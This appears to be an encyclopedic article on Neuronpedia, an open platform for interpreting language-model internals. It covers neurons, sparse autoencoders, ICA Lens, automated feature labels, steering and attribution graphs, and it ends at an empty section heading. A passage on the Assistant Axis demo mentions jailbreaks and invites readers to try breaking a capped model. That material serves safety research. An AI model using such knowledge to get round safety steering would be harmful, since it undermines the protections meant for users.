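# Neuronpedia: Johnny Lin's open platform for exploring the internals of language models

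## What Neuronpedia catalogues: from neurons to features, and neurons again

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for looking inside language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had earlier founded a privacy startup, began it in the summer of 2023. Each page covers one small internal part of one model and shows which texts activate it and how strongly, usually with a short explanation of what it seems to represent. According to its home page in late November 2026, the site had more than five terabytes of data to browse and over 50 million entries to search.

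The kind of model part that Neuronpedia catalogues has changed over the years. Lin started with neurons, then moved in early 2024 to features, which researchers extract from a model with a separate tool. In November 2026 he added 8.6 million neurons. These changes reflect a disagreement in interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) about which unit is worth an entry.

### Neurons and the residual stream

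A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model Lin started with, uses 768 numbers per token. The list passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing text.

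Part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time, and its single units are the neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer. A neuron computes one activation per token from what it reads in the residual stream. It then writes something back: as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, it adds its activation times one fixed vector. Leaving aside a constant, the whole MLP's output is therefore

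$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the vector it always writes. So there are two things to find out about a neuron, namely when it fires and what it adds when it does.

Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many don't seem to. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The network does this by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mix of many neurons, and keeping the directions nearly at right angles so that they interfere little. But *Superposition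 is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when the directions are exactly at right angles but don't line up with the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Given an activation $x$, it computes

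$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b'$$

Here $f$ is a long list of feature activations, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero (the simplest version replaces negative numbers with zero), and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The SAE is trained to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while activating few entries of $f$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, which ideally stands for one concept. Many papers, and parts of Neuronpedia, use "latent" to mean "feature".

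As a toy example, suppose a model's activation has only two numbers, and the model represents cats as (1, 1), cars as (1, −1) and Tuesdays as (−1, 0), each scaled by how strongly the text brings it up. A text about cats gives (3, 3) and a text about cars gives (3, −3). The first number is 3 both times, so on its own it looks like a polysemantic unit. Now take an SAE with three features and zero biases. Its encoder rows are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0), and its decoder columns are the three concept directions. For (3, 3), the encoder gives 3, 0 and −3. Setting the negative number to zero leaves f = (3, 0, 0), which means "cats, strength 3", and the decoder returns (3, 3) exactly.

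The SAE can also make mistakes. A text about cats at strength 3 and Tuesdays at strength 2 gives (3, 3) + (−2, 0) = (1, 3). The encoder's output is 2, −1 and −1, so the SAE detects cats at strength 2, fails to detect Tuesdays, and reconstructs (2, 2) instead of (1, 3). Two numbers can represent three concepts only if the pairs that interfere with each other rarely occur together. Real SAEs work with far more numbers, but their reconstructions also contain some error.

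A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Because it approximates a step of the model's computation rather than redescribing one set of activations, as an SAE does, it is useful for tracing how a model gets from one layer to the next.

### The game, and the turn to features

Lin built the first version of the site in about three weeks, without any of this machinery. It was a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and drew on data and code from OpenAI and on Neuroscope, the researcher Neel Nanda's collection of texts that activate neurons. Lin soon turned it into a game. Players saw passages that had activated a neuron and typed in a guess at what the passages had in common, and a language model scored their explanations. The game had pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop that sold hats. Lin hoped to use the answers to train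 models to explain neurons accurately.

Players did fairly well. When the game left beta in 2023, Lin reported more than 3,000 explanations, over half of which had scored above GPT-4's own. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) gives a total of over 10,000, half of them above GPT-4's. The two figures are consistent as counts from different dates. Both are small compared with the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model even then, which shows the limits of the approach.

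As soon as Lin posted the game on the forum LessWrong, several readers raised a more basic complaint. They thought neurons were the wrong unit, or at least couldn't be the only one. One pointed out that a page listing the texts that activate a neuron leaves out what the neuron reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so two neurons might fire on similar-looking tokens but do completely different things. The game had given the same reader a neuron with the machine-written label "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings". The reader found that the label didn't fit at all, but couldn't come up with a better one. Another reader blamed superposition and asked for a button to mark a neuron as a polysemantic mess. A third, who was already extracting directions with sparse dictionaries, offered to supply some.

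Lin had listed the same worry among the project's risks, and he accepted the offer. By the end of the beta, the game also included about 3,000 working features that Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart had extracted with SAEs. Lin found these features less polysemantic than neurons, but there were too few of them because computing power was limited.

In early 2024, Neuronpedia dropped the game and became a platform for people working with SAEs. Lin credits the direction of Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had published SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small, and says the change was made because the game served only one facet of one research question. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* justifies the platform mostly on engineering grounds. Producing and storing a page for every feature is hard even for a model as small as GPT-2, and would get harder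 as researchers trained more SAEs on larger models. Scale was also a problem for human explainers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to go through by hand. By March 2025, the site held more than 60 million features and similar objects from 11 models, along with over 50 million explanations.

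### Neurons again, and ICA Lens

On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, more than 200 times the number in GPT-2 Small, and 1.3 million community explanations. The post's title, "'Neuron'pedia and ICA Lens", is partly a joke about the site's name, since the site had spent almost three years on something other than neurons.

The other half of the release covers directions in the residual stream rather than neurons. It uses ICA Lens, which, unlike SAEs, finds these directions without training a network. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) start from the computing power that SAEs require. Gemma Scope, a set of several hundred SAEs released by Google DeepMind, took more than 20% as much as training GPT-3. They ask how much can be learned about a model before using that much computing power.

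Their idea is that a meaningful direction is selective. Measure a model's activations along a random direction, over many tokens, and the values form something close to a bell curve (a Gaussian). Along a direction that stands for, say, legal language, the values sit near zero on most tokens and jump on a few. One standard measure of the difference is excess kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \frac{E[(s-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

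where $s$ is the value along the direction, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A bell curve scores 0. A direction that reads 0 on 99 tokens in 100 and 10 on the remaining one scores about 95. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from well before language models, looks for the directions that are least like a bell curve, using a smoother measure of the same kind.

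For each layer, Liu and Han collect a million activations, scale them all to the same length, and then center and rescale the data so that it varies equally in every direction. The algorithm then rotates the axes to make the values along them as far from Gaussian as possible. Without the scaling to equal length, a few tokens with huge activations disrupt the fit. On GPT-2 Small, the plain algorithm settled on usable answers in 2 of 12 layers. With the scaling, and a rule that tolerates a few unsettled components, it did so in 10.

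ICA produces at most as many components as the residual stream has dimensions, whereas a typical SAE has tens of thousands of features. The results of the two methods partly overlap. The *ICA Lens* project page gives the example of a component in Gemma 2 2B for narratives centered on women, whose nearest SAE feature has a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would mean the same direction). Many other components have no close SAE counterpart. ICA components and SAE features also activate differently across a text. In a sentence about a bank, SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span, while ICA components rose and fell across "bank", "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash".

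To test whether the directions are useful, Liu and Han switched off the components most tied to one category and checked whether a classifier for that category failed while the others kept working. ICA did better than public SAEs with a small or medium number of components switched off. Its advantage shrinks at 500, because that is already a large share of the available components. Liu and Han tested only small models, with at most about two billion parameters, and they recommend ICA for a first look and SAEs for finer detail.

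### Which unit?

The neuron release came amid work arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata's essay made a much broader claim in October. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

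The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Much also depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone reading only the top texts might well call that polysemantic, but Cammarata calls it growth into neighboring territory. The essay offers a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number.

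A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialist sub-networks of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, though, and all of the sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed on each token kept rising, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons make sense,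 but a reader who understood every neuron could still have to account for hundreds of thousands of them on a single token.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons write rather than what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated. The automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The LessWrong reader complained about this blind spot in 2023, and looking at the neuron's output removes it in this case.

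Features have also drawn criticism. SAEs and ICA both assume that a direction keeps its meaning when it is scaled or added to another direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. This shows that the assumption can fail in common language models, but because Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect, the result is weak evidence of how often the assumption fails for ordinary features.

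The two units may suit different places in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not into the neurons, because packing them in everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors gives arguments for this view, but it is not yet an experimental finding. If it is right, SAEs or ICA would still be needed alongside readable neurons, because the residual stream would still hold more concepts than it has dimensions.

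## Feature pages and automated explanations

SAEs are trained without labeled concepts, so a new feature is only a direction with an index number, and someone still has to work out what it represents. The feature's page on Neuronpedia, called its dashboard, collects the evidence for its meaning.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report training SAEs at three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models (roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters): the residual stream, the output of the MLP, and the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Each SAE has from about 16,000 to about a million features.

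Their activation function, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 3 stays 3, so a weak, accidental match doesn't activate the feature and a strong match isn't reduced.

Few outsiders could have produced such a collection, which took about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations in addition to the computing power. Earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, sometimes of a model that outsiders couldn't download. The files Google DeepMind released contain only numbers. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher has to run the model and the SAE over millions of tokens and collect the passages where the feature fires. Neuronpedia does this once, so each researcher doesn't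 have to. It also built the interactive demo that accompanied *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's public announcement.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all ten models, whereas the first release covered a chat model with only a few SAEs. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported dashboards for more than 64 million features across the ten models, with some pages and labels still to come.

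Google's download page *gemma scope 2 4b it* directs people choosing between SAE widths to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features each width yields. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team behind the release had by then lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but still hoped others would find the tools useful.

### One dashboard, part by part

One example is feature 31 of a 16,384-feature SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. The top of its Neuronpedia page lists three labels, each from a different language model. The longest is "references to engines, engine performance, and related technical specifications", and the other two are both "engine".

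The core of a dashboard is its list of top activating texts, the passages where the feature activated most strongly, with each token shaded by activation strength. For the engine page, Neuronpedia ran 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from a public text collection. Readers sometimes have to interpret the shading. In an example from Google DeepMind's announcement, a feature fires on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The feature seems to be about idioms, but readers can see this only from the whole phrases, because the two words have little in common.

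The choice of texts also affects whether a feature fires. A feature for refusing requests, for example, would have little chance to fire on ordinary web pages, so for one chat-model feature in Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from two collections of chatbot conversations.

Next come the positive and negative logits. A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. Multiplying a feature's direction $d$ by the same matrix gives the feature's direct effect on every score:

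$$\ell = d\,W_U$$

(This leaves out a rescaling step that models apply just before.) The engine feature's ten highest values, from 0.94 to 1.21, all belong to singular and plural forms of "engine", with and without capitals or a leading space. Its ten lowest, from −0.49 to −0.40, belong to a mix of code fragments and words in several languages. For some other features, the lowest values are more informative. Neuronpedia has a feature from another collection whose ten most suppressed tokens are all forms of "screen", while the tokens it promotes are mostly programming identifiers.

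The calculation takes little compute because it uses no text, but it skips every later layer. The engine feature is about halfway up a 42-layer model, and the layers above it can change or cancel its effect.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The engine feature has a density of 0.156%, which would be about 4,900 of the 3.1 million tokens. Features with a much higher density are often hard to name. One such feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 2.132% of tokens, and the tokens it promotes include "and", "to", "for" and "has".

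Users can also test a feature live on any text they type in. Neuronpedia's servers run the model and the SAE on the text, and the page shows the feature's activation on each token. When Lin and Bloom announced the site's switch to SAEs in 2024, they demonstrated this with a GPT-2 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars. In a sentence that mentioned Obi-Wan and Palpatine, the feature fired on both names.

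Neuronpedia's home page describes two kinds of search. A user can enter a description to get features whose labels have a similar meaning, or enter a passage to get the features that fire most strongly on it. Only the second reliably finds features whose labels are wrong or missing.

### How a language model writes a label

The older of Neuronpedia's main labeling methods comes from OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons, by Steven Bills and colleagues. Neuronpedia lists it as *oai_token-act-pair* and credits it to OpenAI, with changes by Lin to support newer models. An explainer language model receives passages as a list of tokens, each paired with the feature's activation, and writes a short description of what activates the feature.

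The method also includes a way to score the description. A second model sees only the label and some passages, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here is an invented example with two competing labels:

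| | The | engine | of | the | old | car | stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted from "engines" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cars" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Only some labels have scores, and scoring costs more than labeling. The label "engines" scores 0.97 and "cars" scores 0.08. *SAE Features*, a guide to Neuronpedia, gives scores on a scale up to 100.

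This method gives the explainer information about what activates a feature but not about how the feature affects the output. In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a replacement, np_max-act-logits, that adds some of the missing information. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it is an attempt to replicate the method Anthropic used for its own attribution graphs. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest activations, 24 tokens of text around each, a separate list of the tokens that came immediately after each peak, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. Its instructions call for a very short answer and give examples of padding to avoid.

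Lin illustrates the change with three features from Gemma 2 2B's transcoders. The old method described one as a mix of locations, political words and code. The tokens that feature promoted were all cities, and its new label is "cities". For another feature, the old method produced only "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the new list, the token after every peak was an 8, so the label became "say 8". The last example shows the difference in length, as "sounds" replaced a somewhat inaccurate 23-word description.

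The tokens promoted by the "Say 8" feature had nothing to do with the number 8, so the label rests entirely on what came next in the sampled texts. That evidence doesn't establish that the feature makes the model say 8, as the label implies. The feature might raise the chance of an 8 through later layers, which the promoted tokens wouldn't show, or it might just tend to fire where an 8 follows.

Lin admits that an explainer that aims for brevity and mostly sees lists of tokens may miss subtle patterns that run over longer texts. Lin hadn't yet found an example and asked readers to send one in. The choice of explainer model can also affect the label. Neuronpedia's page for the method lists two labels for the same Gemma 2 2B feature, whose top passage contains the word "non-consecutively". Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "con", and GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". The first label describes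 letters inside a word and the second describes a kind of document, so they would lead a reader to expect very different things from the feature.

Labels also go out of date. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that in late 2025 the site relabeled many Gemma Scope features with a newer method for models that reason before they answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

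Both of these methods ask an outside model what a set of passages has in common. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, translates an activation directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few paragraphs, $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average error of the round trip:

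$$\mathcal{L} = E\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received activations as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This alone explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to 60% to 80%. At 70%, the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

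Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for drifting keep it readable, but it can still contain confabulations, which are details the verbalizer made up. For instance, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right even when the specifics are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighboring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises readers to look for themes and to check findings with other methods.

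Neuronpedia hosts natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) also tried giving the verbalizer an SAE feature's direction instead of a real activation, a use the method wasn't built for. Sometimes it produced a reasonable description that matched the feature's top texts. They call the trial "super unscientific" and say they have no idea why it works when it does. If it held up, it would be cheaper than paying a leading model for each label, and it would need no prompt or selected examples. But confabulation is harder to catch, because a feature's direction comes from no particular text. An NLA's description of a real activation can be compared with the text the activation came from, while its description of a feature can only be checked against passages that activate the feature.

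Lin and Chanin also tried three ways to score existing labels with an NLA. In one, they passed the label to the reconstructor and measured the cosine similarity between its output and the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, and they suspect a conceptual error in the approach. That seems plausible, since the reconstructor learned to turn paragraphs, rather than a word or two, into whole activations, which contain much more than one feature.

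Comparing text with text worked better. The verbalizer describes the feature, and the score is how close that description is in meaning to the existing label. Using only the last paragraph of the description helped slightly, because these particular NLAs happen to describe the token itself there. Lin and Chanin call this version "extremely hacky". Even when it works, the score measures agreement between two machine-written descriptions, which could both be wrong.

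### How far to trust a label

Live testing exists partly because maximum activating examples can be misleading, as Lin and Bloom said when they announced the switch to SAEs. Those examples show only a feature's strongest activations. The engine feature would fire on thousands of tokens in its sample, more than anyone would read through. Testing a few sentences of one's own can sometimes decide between two labels that both fit the top texts. For one feature of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini's label is about percentages in general, especially in finance, and GPT-5's is about fixed-rate securities. If the feature fires on "a 20% chance of rain", the narrower label is wrong.

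It is harder to notice when a feature fails to activate on text where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new ones like them. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1 mini the feature's label. In early trials, including it had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because labels are sometimes too general.

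Researchers sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature Gemma Scope SAE, of which 2,061 fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages they were tested on. But among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were bad, human judges rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature alongside real activating passages, without knowing which were which. They found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the real ones.

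About 6% of the features that looked best had a serious gap. That isn't many, but dashboards don't mark them, and the filtering probably favored simple features. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stops firing on text where a more specific one such as "algebra" fires. Gemma Scope 2 used Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, but in tests by Tian and colleagues, wider Matryoshka SAEs were also less sensitive.

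A high score doesn't guarantee that the label describes something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from random transformers can score as well as features from trained ones, even though a random transformer has learned nothing from text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object to inferring a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. They argue that this yields only a correlation and doesn't show what would change in the model if the feature were absent. They start from the model's weights instead. For each feature, they take the tokens it promotes most and check whether these have similar spellings, whether the model represents them as similar, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few of them. On average across layers, about 24% of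 features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests.

The three quarters of features that failed aren't necessarily meaningless. Liu and Deng chose the cutoffs themselves, setting each at the median of one layer, and only features tied to a tight group of tokens can pass the tests. The engine feature would probably pass easily. "Cities" might well fail on spelling alone, though its label seems fine.

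The features that pass the tests affect the output as predicted. Liu and Deng switched off each one on the text that activated it most, and compared the result with switching off a similar-sized feature that had failed. Switching off the passing feature changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

They also found features that mainly affect attention in the next layer. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others change how much attention a token receives from later ones. Switching off a feature of the first kind disturbed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as switching off a matched feature, for the median pair in each test. This role may not show up in the activating texts or the promoted tokens, in which case an explainer given only those can't describe it in a label. Live testing can't reveal it either,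 because it shows where a feature fires but not how that affects the model. Finding the effect requires changing the feature while the model runs.

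## Steering and attribution graphs

Changing a model's output by adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs is called steering. At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength adds the feature and a negative one pushes away from it. Every later layer then works with the altered activation.

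In the earlier toy example, cats were (1, 1), cars were (1, −1) and Tuesdays were (−1, 0), and a text about cars gave (3, −3). Adding cats at strength 2 gives (5, −1), which the SAE breaks down into cars at 3 and cats at 2, as intended. But adding Tuesdays at strength 2 gives (1, −3), which the SAE breaks down into cars at 2 and no Tuesdays. Real models have many more dimensions in which to keep directions apart, but steering can still disturb concepts the user didn't choose.

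To steer a model on Neuronpedia, a user picks the model, searches for a feature and sets its strength. When steering from an attribution graph, the user also chooses the token position where the change is applied.

### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

A user who wants a model to talk about baseball can steer it, but can also just ask. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these two approaches and several others on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's feature labels. Each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

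$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. An answer loses points on the concept if the steering is too weak and on fluency if it is too strong.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
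| ReFT-r1 | A direction learned from labeled examples | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | The direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |

SAEs scored lowest of these five methods, behind even DiffMean, which only subtracts one average from another. Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page lets visitors browse directions for Gemma 2 9B from ReFT-r1, a competing method, as they would browse SAE features.

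Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated labels. If a label is wrong, the test checks whether a feature produces a concept that it doesn't represent. Even an accurate label may describe only what activates a feature, not what the feature makes the model write.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had put on their own Stack Exchange posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After discarding rare tags and features that scored low on a separate measure of steering ability, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also clamped each feature, setting its activation to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. Clamping a feature from activation $a$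 to $\alpha$ is the same as adding $(\alpha - a)d$.

On several of the 11 forums, SAE steering now scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. A hundred random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the test setup. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing it for each concept.

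The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The procedure also starts from features that match a tag well, whereas AxBench started from a list of concepts, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well but not that a user will find one for a particular concept. Selection clearly mattered, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels.

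Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking what a feature does.

### The Assistant Axis

Steering can also use directions other than SAE features. In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic released a demo built on the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a chat model's usual assistant persona. A model can drift from that persona over a long or emotional conversation, and the demo tracks the drift.

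It also shows how activation capping can limit this. Capping acts only when the activation's value along the direction leaves a set range, and moves it back to the edge of that range. Ordinary steering adds the same amount all the time, so capping should disturb normal conversations less.

Visitors can compare the default and capped versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using prepared conversations or their own. Chanin and colleagues describe the capped version as less prone to harmful or sycophantic answers and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They said it was "not unbreakable" and invited readers to try to break it. Testing it on new conversations is valuable because prepared examples can't show how often capping fails.

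### How an attribution graph is built

Steering shows what a feature can do, but a user first has to know which feature to try. Hundreds or thousands of features may be active on a prompt, and most have little to do with the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

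Building an attribution graph starts with substituting transcoders for the model's MLP layers, so that sparse features replace the neurons. The preferred version is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A per-layer transcoder covers only its own layer. With cross-layer transcoders, a concept that the model reinforces over many layers can appear as one feature instead of a long chain of near-copies, but this also makes the graph's structure differ from the model's own.

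On a small 18-layer model, a replacement built with Anthropic's largest set of transcoders predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. The method therefore adds back whatever the transcoders missed at each layer and token. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt being analyzed, because the corrections are specific to it. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.

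Two more parts of the model stand in the way of a simple diagram. Attention decides how much each token takes from each earlier one, and normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. The method records the attention patterns and the normalization factors on the prompt and freezes them. Everything between one feature and the next is then just multiplication by constants and addition, so the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a single number:

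$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them is 3. If a "state" feature also adds 0.8 and an error node adds 0.7, the "Texas" feature receives 4.5 in total, of which 0.7 is unexplained.

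The graph has nodes for features, errors, the prompt's tokens, and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so users can't trace them back to earlier nodes.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of these rescaled edges, then $A^2$ covers all two-step paths, $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

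$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Nodes and edges with little influence on the output are removed. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth and lose about 20% of the explained behavior. A person then groups similar features into "supernodes" such as "Texas", which remains slow work. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post by Giuseppe Birardi that proposes automating this step, cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an expert.

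### The 2025 release

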